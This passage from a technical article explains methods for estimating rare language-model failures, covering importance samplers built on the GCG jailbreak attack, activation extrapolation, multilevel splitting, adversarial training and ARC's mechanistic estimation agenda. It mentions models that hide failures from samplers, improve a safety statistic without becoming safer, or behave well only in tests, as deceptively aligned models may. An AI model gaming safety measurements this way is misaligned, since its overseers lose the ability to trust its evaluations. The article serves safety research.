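4. Compute the gradients for the batch and add them to a running average, in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
5. Use the new scores to make helpful tokens more likely, and go back to step 2.

The final estimate is the average of the estimates from 256 batches. The weights are easy to calculate because p(x) and q(x) are both products of token probabilities.

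ITGIS cannot represent a failure that depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tokens, and the target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. On average, no token raises the logit more than any other, so they all get the same score and the proposal stays equal to D. Only one draw in 1,000 then has a matching pair.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead, using the target logit M(x) as s(x). It cannot draw from the resulting distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs:

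1. Draw a starting input from D.
2. Pick a random position and compute the gradient of the target logit there.
3. Suggest a replacement token, favouring those that are likely under D and that the gradient predicts will raise the target logit.
4. Calculate q(x′)φ(x|x′) / [q(x)φ(x′|x)], where x′ is the changed input and φ(x′|x) is the chance of suggesting x′ from x. Accept the change with this probability, or always if the ratio is above 1.
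5. Return to step 2, starting from the current input whether or not it has changed.

The rule in step 4 corrects for the bias in the suggestions, so over a long walk each input appears in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at a time, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and recorded the next 2,048. MHIS can find the matching pair because, once one token is in place, the gradient at the other position can point to its match. But neighbouring steps differ by at most one token, so the samples are far from independent, and a walk may stay near one kind of failure for a long time.

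The importance weight in MHIS is Z · e^(−M(x)/T), where Z is a constant that the program estimates from the same samples. (The pseudocode in the paper has this weight upside down, though the formula in the text is right.)

MHIS adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that computes token strings to jailbreak a model. GCG uses gradients to pick token replacements that make the attack more effective. MHIS also uses gradients to suggest replacements, but it accepts or rejects each one in a way that ensures researchers can compute how over-represented every input is. Wu and Hilton conclude that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if its importance weights can be computed.

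### Training with and without the weights

Adversarial training normally omits the importance weights and treats every failure the attacker finds as equally important. In the example with groups A and B, an attacker that works like the proposal at T = 1 would give A a share of 0.01 and B a share of 0.5, after rounding.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under D | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Probability under the attacker | 0.01 | 0.5 |
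| Importance weight | 0.01 | 0.0000002 |
| Share of training effort with weights | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of training effort without weights | 2% | 98% |

Adding the weights shifts training from emphasizing B fifty times as much as A to emphasizing A a thousand times as much as B.

Weighted training is the right choice if D describes the inputs that the model will receive and all failures are equally harmful. With a million queries a day, A causes about 100 failures a day and B causes one every ten days, so eliminating B would barely change the total.

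Unweighted training makes more sense if the input distribution may change. If somebody publishes the inputs in B and they grow to 1% of traffic, they will cause 10,000 failures a day. Dropping the weights amounts to assuming that future inputs will come from the attacker's distribution instead of D. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes adversarial training as changing D to raise the expected failure rate while changing the model to lower it. But the attacker's distribution is rarely a good forecast of real traffic, and it may reflect the attacker's habits more than the actual risk.

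Differences in harm can also justify changing the original weights. If a failure in B does a thousand times as much damage as one in A, the two groups contribute equally to expected harm. A developer can account for this by multiplying each importance weight by the amount of harm.

Weighted training can be erratic even when it is right in principle. A batch of 100 inputs from this attacker contains, on average, one from A and 50 from B, and an input from A has 50,000 times the weight of one from B. About 37% of batches contain nothing from A, so they provide almost no information about the main source of failures. A developer could make training steadier by using larger batches, limiting the weights or finding a proposal closer to the true distribution of failures, but limiting the weights shifts effort back towards B.

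The two methods also treat failing inputs differently. Following the formula lowers the probability of failure, whereas adversarial training usually raises the probability of a particular good answer, such as a refusal. If the model can only fail or give that answer, both methods change the network in the same direction. Otherwise, lowering the probability of failure doesn't determine what the model will do instead.

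### When nobody can calculate the weights

To calculate a weight, a tester needs the probability of the input under both distributions. Human red-teaming provides neither, because no one can say how likely a contractor was to write a particular passage or calculate its exact probability among the messages of millions of users.

The probability q(x) that an attacker produces prompt x is only sometimes easier to compute when the attacker is automated. If a language model writes the prompt in a single pass, q(x) is the product of its token probabilities. But many automated attackers write hundreds of prompts and keep the best, or revise a prompt after seeing the reply. Computing q(x) then requires summing the probabilities of all the ways the attacker could have arrived at the same prompt.

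Parulekar and Liu point out that the original probability p(x) is a problem even for ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by choosing artificial distributions with independent tokens. They suggest using a separate text-generating model to define D, which would make p(x) computable for realistic text. The estimate would then apply to that model's text, and its relevance to real users would depend on how closely that text matches theirs.

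If a tester can compute p(x) but not q(x), the failures found still give a lower bound on the failure rate. At temperature 0, this bound is the sum of p(x) over the distinct failing inputs. The bound is almost useless for long prompts. If each token in a 50-token prompt has a probability of one in ten, the prompt adds only 10^-50 to the bound, even if many similar prompts also fail.

Weights are easier to obtain when the prompt is fixed and only the answers vary. For example, the weighted ensemble method from Liu and colleagues gives each answer a known weight without a separate proposal distribution. A developer could use those weights when training on the failures the method finds.

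### When the estimate falls but the failure rate does not

An importance sampling estimate can be unbiased for a fixed model and still be a poor training target. The simplest reason is that training removes only the failures the sampler finds. If a developer uses the proposal at T = 0.5 and eliminates group B, the estimate falls from one in ten million to zero, but the true failure rate falls by only 0.1% because group A remains.

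Training might also make failures harder to find without making them rarer. ITGIS and MHIS both rely on the gradient of the target logit. If training flattens that gradient around a group of failing inputs, the samplers may stop finding those inputs even though the model still fails on them.

A developer who lowers the MHIS estimate by ordinary gradient descent can even make the model worse. With the estimated value of Z put in, the formula is

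Σ f(x_i) e^(−M(x_i)/T) / Σ e^(−M(x_i)/T),

where f(x_i) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. At temperature 0, f has no useful gradient, but M does. With the sampled inputs held fixed, the easiest way to reduce the estimate is to raise the target logit on failing inputs, since this lowers their weights. The harmful token then becomes a stronger favourite on exactly the inputs that already produce it. To avoid this, the program has to treat the weights as fixed numbers and take the gradient only through a smooth version of the failure chance.

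*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a related problem. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a language model that had to keep a password secret and an agent that had to avoid hazards on a grid, with the aim of making the forecasts of Jones and colleagues more accurate. The simplest version of this training often made failures more predictable by making many of them worse, because the forecasts tended to be too high and raising the actual risk brought it closer to the forecast. They solved this by blocking any part of an update that would increase the risk on a task. The training targeted forecast error, so this isn't direct evidence about training on an estimated failure rate, but it shows that a model can improve a safety statistic without becoming safer.

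Random error is a problem even without gradient descent. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally unsafe versions of a model, using 100 draws from the T = 1 proposal for each. About seven versions will have no draws from group A, and they will look around a thousand times safer than the others. If the developer picks the version with the lowest estimate, it will almost certainly be one of these.

Fresh samples correct for this kind of luck, but they don't reveal failures that the proposal never samples. A developer should therefore check the final model with a proposal that wasn't used in training, preferably one that searches differently. If the failure rate is high enough to measure with ordinary samples, counting failures in those is even safer.

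### When nobody can find a failure

Importance sampling is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, because both need examples of failure. If the sampler finds none, it estimates the failure rate as zero and provides nothing to train on. Parulekar and Liu found that ITGIS and MHIS often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events. Schwarzer and Niekum add that designing a good proposal usually requires knowing where the failures are, which is much of what the tester wanted to find out. They also note that deliberately producing many failures may be unacceptable if each one does real damage.

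Wu and Hilton give an example in which search is hopeless but estimation is easy. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 zeros and ones, and counts as failing only when it produces one particular string. A random input has about a 1 in 2^256 (roughly 10^77) chance of causing a failure, so finding one would take about that many attempts. Changing a single character of the input changes the output unpredictably, so there is no way to tell whether a search is getting closer. Importance sampling would therefore return an estimate of zero, and adversarial training would have no examples to train on.

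But if we treat the output as random, its probability is 2^-256. A tester can check this assumption on easier cases. For instance, about one output in a million should begin with 20 zeros, which is common enough to count. Wu and Hilton hope that similar reasoning about a network's activations can estimate the probability of failures that no search can find.

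## Can a failure rate be estimated from activations without finding a failure?

Wu and Hilton's first attempts at such reasoning, which they call activation extrapolation, use the activations in a network's last layer and the logits computed from them. A tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to these values and estimates the failure rate from its tail. None of the inputs has to cause a failure. In slides about the work, Wu and Hilton describe the approach as "non-constructive" because it gives a failure rate without an example of a failure. Angell and colleagues also work with activations, but they shift them to make failures common, so their method still requires counting failures.

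They compared it with importance sampling on the same simple kind of failure as before, in which one chosen target token gets the highest logit. Hilton uses "tree" as an example in his talk.

### A bell curve for the logit gap

The simpler of the two methods is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each input x, it records the gap

Δ(x) = (target token's logit) − (highest logit),

which is zero if the model outputs the target token and negative otherwise. The program calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gap over all the samples. It then treats the gap as normally distributed, so the estimated failure rate is the chance that a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is at least zero. If the average gap is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about 3 in ten million. (In practice, Wu and Hilton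 use a formula based on the height of the curve instead of the area under its tail. ARC explains that the two are close this far from the mean.)

Small errors in the fit can change the estimate greatly. If the true standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 2, the failure rate would be nearly ten times higher. The shape of the curve matters even more. A Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a chance of about one in 1,500 of reaching zero, 2,300 times the normal estimate. The two curves differ much less in the middle, where nearly all the data lie. Hilton says the team ran into this problem when modelling logits as normal, because the curve that fitted most of the data did not describe the tails.

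### Recombining halves of activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) was developed in response to that failure. It keeps the normal model's most useful feature, the ability to split an activation into two independent parts, but drops the assumption that activations are normally distributed.

QLD works on the final activation, a list of 512 numbers in Wu and Hilton's models, from which one linear step produces all the logits. The procedure is:

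1. Run the model on n inputs and record the final activation for each.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting and mixing the coordinates so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, and call its direction d.
4. Split each activation into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b. After whitening, a and b are uncorrelated.
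5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic activations, and report the share of them for which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, but the program doesn't have to check each one. For any fixed b, moving along d changes every logit linearly, so the values of a that give the target token the highest logit form a single interval. After sorting the a values, the program can quickly count how many fall inside the interval. The computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to n rather than n².

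Suppose a and b are numbers and the model fails when a + b is at least 4. A tester draws four samples, written as (a, b): (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). None is a failure, since the largest sum is 2. But combining the a from the first sample with the b from the third gives 2 + 2 = 4, which is a failure. Of the 16 ways to pair an a with a b, this is the only one that fails, so QLD estimates a failure rate of 1/16, or 6.25%. This estimate is exact if a and b are independent and each equals 2 a quarter of the time.

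ARC notes that QLD also needs both parts to contribute about equally to the failure. Suppose a failure requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs, so the failure rate is one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 contains six or seven of each, which produce about 43 synthetic failures among the 4.3 billion combinations and give the correct estimate. If the failure instead depends on b alone, at the same overall rate, the sample almost certainly contains no suitable b, and recombining cannot create one. Wu and Hilton tried several ways of choosing d and settled on the shortest vector, which would be the most likely cause of a failure if activations were normally distributed.

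### Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent

The four samples in the example could also have come from a model in which a and b are never both nonzero. That model never fails, but QLD would still estimate 6.25%. The correlation between a and b is zero in both cases, so whitening can't distinguish them. Zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship, so knowing one part can still reveal something about the other. QLD relies on a presumption of independence, which means it treats the two parts as independent because they are uncorrelated.

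Underestimates are more dangerous. Suppose a and b are each positive or negative at random. Both have size 1 on most inputs but size 10 on one input in 1,000, and the model fails when a + b is at least 20. Both are +10 on a quarter of the unusual inputs, so the true failure rate is one in 4,000. But a and b are each +10 on one input in 2,000, and QLD in effect multiplies these two rates. Its estimate is therefore one in four million, which is a thousand times too low. The correlation is again zero, because the signs are independent. A real network might behave like this if some unusual inputs made many of its activations larger at once.

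Zero correlation implies independence when variables are jointly normal. But Parulekar and Liu note that language model activations have heavy tails and a few dimensions with extreme values, which can remain after whitening. A tester can check whether synthetic activations match real ones by comparing how often milder events occur in each, since those are common enough to count. In the last example, both parts would exceed 5 a thousand times more often in the real samples than in the synthetic ones.

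### The first benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested both methods, along with the importance samplers ITGIS and MHIS from the previous section, on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, capital letters following "He screamed:", English words and Spanish words. The tokens in each input are independent, so an "English" input is a random series of words.

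"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested each method on 256 target tokens per model and input distribution. The tokens were picked at random from those with failure rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured by running the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model runs per estimate. With that budget, naive sampling has only a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million event.

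To score the estimates, they used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in 100,000 as at one in a billion. Underestimates cost more than overestimates. A rate that is ten times too low costs 6.7, and one that is ten times too high costs 1.4. (ARC's summary has the ratio the other way up, which would reverse this.)

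An estimate of exactly zero, which importance sampling can give, has infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all estimates before scoring them, replacing each p with

a·p^c + b.

They chose a, b and c separately for each method, model and input distribution to minimise the loss. To score each token, they fitted these three numbers on the other 255 tokens.

Both importance samplers beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, which is all naive sampling can do once the fit has replaced its zeros with b. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC thinks this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. Each method's performance also depended a good deal on the input distribution.

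This result was disappointing for ARC, whose ideas had inspired QLD. In an online exchange, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone involved in the agenda calls it "a negative result about our agenda", but not a conclusive one, because these were only the first experiments.

The fit makes the ranking hard to apply in practice, because it requires the true rates of 255 other tokens, which nobody testing a real model would have. The fit also removes any constant bias, so a method whose estimates were all 1,000 times too high would get a perfect score. Wu and Hilton therefore measured how well the corrected estimates match the true rates, not how accurate the original estimates were.

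### A loss that allows estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu scored the same kind of estimates without adjusting them first. Their shifted-power Bregman loss for a true rate q and an estimate p is

q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The factor in front of the integral makes a tenfold error add about the same loss at every rate. The parameter α controls how much larger the loss is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. At α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor give the same loss. The table shows the loss for some errors when ε is negligible.

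| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With Parulekar and Liu's value at α = 1.5, the penalty is about 330 if the true rate is one in ten million, but only about 30 if it is one in a billion. ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest events, so their scores partly reflect the choice of ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, those scores changed a great deal, but the main comparisons between methods that rarely return zero held over nearly the whole range.

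### Breaking a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Multilevel splitting is an older technique for simulating rare events. It needs a score that rises as failure gets closer, and here the score s is the logit margin from the previous section, which reaches zero when the model fails. For a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ that end below zero,

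Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ).

If each of nine factors is 10%, their product is one in a billion. A few hundred samples are enough to measure a 10% chance, so the whole estimate might need only thousands of samples instead of billions.

The hard part is getting samples for the later factors. To measure the second one, a tester needs activations that are typical of those above L₁, and few of the original samples qualify. GA-AMLS produces more of them as follows:

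1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs, record the activations near the end of the network and whiten them.
2. Choose a prior, a distribution meant to describe ordinary activations. Parulekar and Liu give each whitened coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom.
3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations and calculate the score of each.
4. Set the threshold so that 40% of them are above it. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
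5. Move each copy through 900 small random steps. The steps tend to lead towards activations that are more likely under the prior, and the program rejects any step that takes the score below the threshold. This spreads the copies out, so that they are no longer duplicates.
6. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions.

A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4 multiplied by itself 23 times is a little under one in a billion.

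By the end, GA-AMLS has found activations for which the model would output the target token. These are failures in a sense, but they are lists of numbers rather than text, and there may be no input that produces them. Searching among activations is easier than searching among inputs because activations, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts.

Eshra and colleagues apply the same splitting idea to prompts, which does produce real failures. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, so it can be run on commercial models. They searched for prompts that made a model write until it reached its length limit, and scored each prompt by the length of the reply. RareTrap reached this event within 1,900 calls to GPT-5.4 and 3,700 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. In four tests on open models, its average estimates agreed with direct counts. But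 reply length rises gradually, so it can be used to pick out prompts that are closer to the limit, and many harmful behaviours may offer no such signal. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Eshra and colleagues do not present their results as failure rates in real use.

### Why the ranking flips

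The next table shows the average losses that Parulekar and Liu report over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
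| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS performs best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. The near tie is due to one input distribution, the hexadecimal strings, on which GA-AMLS scored 273 and QLD 66 (lower is better). On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD 52.

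When the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, QLD has the lowest loss at all three model sizes because it usually overestimates. Its loss for the one-layer model is about 5 on most input distributions, the same as if every estimate were 400 times too high. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the true rates, but a few are much too low. At α = 2, an estimate that is 10,000 times too low has a loss of about 10,000. One such estimate among 256 tokens adds 39 to the average loss, which is several times QLD's average.

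Both activation methods do far better here than ITGIS and MHIS, which did better in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Most of this reversal probably comes from dropping the fit, which had turned the samplers' zeros into reasonable guesses and corrected QLD's tendency to estimate too high. Some of it comes from a bug that Parulekar and Liu found in Wu and Hilton's published code for QLD, which wrongly rejected some valid vectors when looking for the shortest one. Fixing the bug improved QLD's results.

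A tester might recover some of the benefit of the fit by calibrating on events common enough to count directly. But QLD overestimates more as events become rarer, so a correction that works at one in 10,000 would probably be too small at one in a billion.

### Which errors should cost more?

Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing α to suit the purpose, with about 1.5 for comparing methods fairly and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. If the aim is to predict how many failures will occur, there is another reason to prefer α = 2. Suppose a tester believes that a failure rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The expected number of failures over a billion queries is then about 500, or one in two million, which is also the estimate that minimises the expected loss at α = 2. At α = 1.5, the estimate that does so is one in 32 million, because the factor in front of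 the integral gives more weight to the case where the true rate is lower. A developer who planned on that figure would expect 32 failures instead of 500.

When a tester is very unsure of a rate, a good estimate of the expected number of failures will usually look too high. QLD's high estimates, however, are a side effect of treating dependent parts as independent rather than a result of this kind of caution, and on another model the same error could make its estimates too low. Even in this benchmark, QLD sometimes estimated far too low. Hexadecimal strings account for about 90% of its loss of 2,017 for the two-layer model.

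Multiplying GA-AMLS estimates by a safety factor large enough to correct the worst underestimates would make the accurate ones thousands of times too high.

GA-AMLS takes about seven minutes per target token, roughly 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS. Parulekar and Liu ran both with Wu and Hilton's settings, so the table does not show how the samplers would perform with as much computation as GA-AMLS.

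### How far to trust the estimates

GA-AMLS's best average score at α = 1.5 was 17, the same score a method would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. Many of its estimates were much closer than that, and a few were much worse. The standard deviation of its errors across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and input distribution, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

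Running the estimate again does not expose these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on 264 targets. In each setting, the typical spread between runs for a given token was at most about 25% for GA-AMLS and less for QLD. A tester could easily take such close agreement as a sign of accuracy when the estimate was a thousand times too low.

The underestimates seem to come mainly from GA-AMLS's prior. In a small test with 12 target tokens and hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the prior's tails were and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. With a normal prior, 92% of estimates were that low. Heavier tails reduced this to 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with the standard five and none with three. The choice of prior mattered much less on the other two input distributions in the test. A tester could not tell which kind of input distribution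 they had without knowing some of the true rates.

Like QLD, the standard prior treats coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu also tried a prior in which all the coordinates can be extreme together, as in the earlier example where a and b both had size 10. This prior removed the remaining bad estimate on hexadecimal inputs. But that estimate was for only one of 12 tokens (8%), so the result is only a hint that dependence was the cause.

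Noise in the reference rates also limits what the benchmark can show. An event with a rate of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of 48%. Yang and colleagues criticise Wu and Hilton's benchmark for relying on so few occurrences. The noise is small compared with the estimators' errors, but it can affect close comparisons. GA-AMLS had its greatest advantage on the rarest events, and it no longer led for the two-layer model at α = 1.5 once Parulekar and Liu excluded targets with fewer than 20 occurrences. For targets with at least 2,000 occurrences (a rate above about 5 in ten million), QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

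### From single tokens to harmful answers

A simple filter can stop a model from writing one particular token, so preventing that doesn't require an elaborate estimate. ARC acknowledges this and says the failures it worries about involve long chains of text or interaction with the outside world. One way to apply single-token estimates to such failures is to use a second language model as the detector. ARC's example is a prompt asking GPT-4 whether some code contains bugs, and the goal is to estimate the probability that its response ends with "YES". A tester could then try to extrapolate from the second model's activations before its final answer. Neither benchmark tests this, and a tester would have little basis for assuming that the tail of those activations represents bugs or harms that appear in none of the samples.

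The restriction to independent input tokens matters less for activation extrapolation than for importance sampling, because GLD and QLD need only samples of inputs, not their probabilities. They could therefore run unchanged on real conversations, for which nobody can calculate importance weights. The same is true of GA-AMLS. The benchmark doesn't test these methods on real conversations, where they would be most useful, and no one knows yet whether their assumptions hold there.

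All the results come from transformers with at most four layers, and the methods use only the end of the network. Hilton says the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. The choice of activations can greatly affect the estimate. When Liu and colleagues applied their weighted ensemble method to one event with a rate of about 2 in 100,000, they grouped unfinished answers by the last token's activations in a single layer. The estimates ranged from 94% too low to 101% too high, depending on the layer and on when the program switched to grouping by the detector's score.

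A more basic problem is that extrapolation can only extend patterns that appear in the samples. Suppose the gap in GLD has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary inputs, but a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 inputs activates a separate part of the network and gives the target token the highest logit. The true failure rate is then at least one in 100,000. A set of 65,536 samples has a 52% chance of not containing the phrase, in which case GLD estimates 3 in ten million, more than 30 times too low. If the phrase occurs once in ten million inputs, the samples will almost certainly miss it, however much it changes the network's behaviour. QLD and GA-AMLS have the same problem unless the failure resembles an extreme version of ordinary activations. The separate part of the network would still be present in the weights, which is why ARC's more recent work tries to deduce probabilities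 from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for untrained networks.

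## Could such estimates work on large trained networks?

ARC's attempts to deduce failure rates from a network's weights have so far worked mainly on networks with random weights, which do nothing useful.

ARC illustrates the potential gain with a detector that flags an output only if all three of its conditions hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model and detector shows that the three are independent. The failure rate is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. It would take about 10^18 runs to find one failure by naive sampling.

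ARC says that measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million samples, a million for each. That is too few for a usable estimate. A million samples contain one example of a given condition on average, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none. At least one of the three counts will be zero about 75% of the time, which makes the whole estimate zero. Measuring each probability to within 10% takes about 100 examples, or 100 million samples. The same samples can be used for all three conditions, and the error of the product is then about 17%. This is still far fewer samples than the more than 10^19 that naive sampling would need for the same precision.

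Nearly all of this saving depends on the conditions being independent. If one input in a billion triggers all three, the true failure rate is at least 10^-9, a billion times the estimate. But these inputs account for a thousandth of the cases in which each condition holds, and 100 million samples have only a 10% chance of containing one. Sampling on this scale can't establish that the conditions are independent, so the evidence has to come from the network itself.

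### Passing a distribution through the layers

Covariance propagation is a simple way to get such evidence from the weights. It starts with the mean of each input and the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. It then works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Multiply by the layer's weights. If the weights are W, the means μ become Wμ and the covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
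2. Apply the layer's activation function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Calculate the means and covariances of the result.
3. Treat the result as normally distributed with those means and covariances, and go on to the next layer.

The detector can also be a network, with its layers placed after the model's. The estimated failure rate is then the probability that the last layer outputs "harmful". Gaussian Logit Difference also uses a normal distribution, but it fits the distribution to sampled logits, whereas covariance propagation never runs the model.

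Step 3 is an approximation. Applying ReLU to a standard normal variable gives a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation is negative 25% of the time, but ReLU never outputs a negative number. The error may have little effect in a wide network, because the next layer adds up many such outputs, and sums of many roughly independent numbers are close to normal.

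### Two flaws that ARC found

When the Alignment Research Center introduced this approach to tail risk, it gave two reasons why modelling one layer at a time cannot be enough on its own.

The first is that the method loses track of how the network computed something. Suppose a complicated function h outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on along with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But h is too complicated for the layer-by-layer model to represent how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two results as separate coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5. If a failure required 40 such matches, each with a different function, it would happen every time, but the method would estimate its probability as about one in a trillion.

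The obvious fix is to treat h(x) as a single coin flip that the network uses twice. This requires modeling all the layers together, which leads to the second flaw. In any real run of a network, the activations are consistent, meaning that some input produces all of them. If the model of the activations includes inconsistent sets, the estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own work, because it assigns some chance of failure to checks that always succeed in real runs.

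If the model includes only consistent sets of activations, it describes the network's behaviour on some actual distribution of inputs, so it can give a failure rate above zero only if that distribution includes an input that fails. ARC's example is a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to have one failing input or none, where telling the two cases apart is computationally hard. A sensible estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N), but a method restricted to consistent activations would usually have to give an estimate of zero because it can't find the failing input.

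ARC's suggested solution is to keep only summary quantities, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any real distribution has exactly those values.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC set itself a measurable target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture that a good enough analysis of any network can estimate its average output at least as well as sampling can. Here M is the network together with its detector, θ is its weights, and the input has two parts, c and x. The principle states that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that for every tolerance ε:

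1. G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of M.
2. Averaged over random c, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of M(c, x) over random x.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with n = 1/ε² runs. An explanation is data that describes the network's structure to the estimator. It may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The context c prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, because it would have to contain a separate answer for every possible c, and there isn't room for them.

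"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses it roughly to mean that the estimator deduces the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a function of n bits gives 1 on all 100 inputs that a tester tries, and a simple analysis suggests that its average is 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, which counts the 100 tried inputs as 1 and the rest as 0, unless the function's structure gives a reason to expect 1 elsewhere. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) connects this caution to deceptively aligned models, which may behave well only in tests.

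The two numerical conditions are easy to meet when failures are rare. If the output is 1 with a small probability P and 0 otherwise, its variance is about P, so the second condition allows a squared error of P/n. An estimate of zero has a squared error of P², which is smaller than P/n whenever P is below 1/n. With a budget of n = 10,000 runs, an estimator could therefore return zero for every rate below one in 10,000 and still match sampling. ARC is hopeful because of the third condition. It expects a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

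Replacing "mechanistic" with something a computer could check would help. ARC spent about six months on a stronger conjecture that might have made this possible. It concerned the sum of an estimator's squared errors over increasing budgets. For sampling, the squared error shrinks as 1/n, so the sum grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose sum is finite, and found several for particular problems.

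*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and the researchers verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs. It disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against ARC's agenda as a whole. But "mechanistic" still has no formal substitute, which makes it harder to hand the search for estimators to AI systems. The finite sum would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because some methods that run the network on evenly spaced inputs also achieve it.

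### Wide random networks

The Alignment Research Center began with problems that have no learned structure to explain. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), its mechanistic methods roughly match sampling at estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has, but they do worse than sampling on another counting problem, estimating the permanent of a random matrix.

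The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network that alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying an activation function to each number. Its width n is the number of values in each layer. The researchers drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, then estimated each particular network's average output over standard normal inputs.

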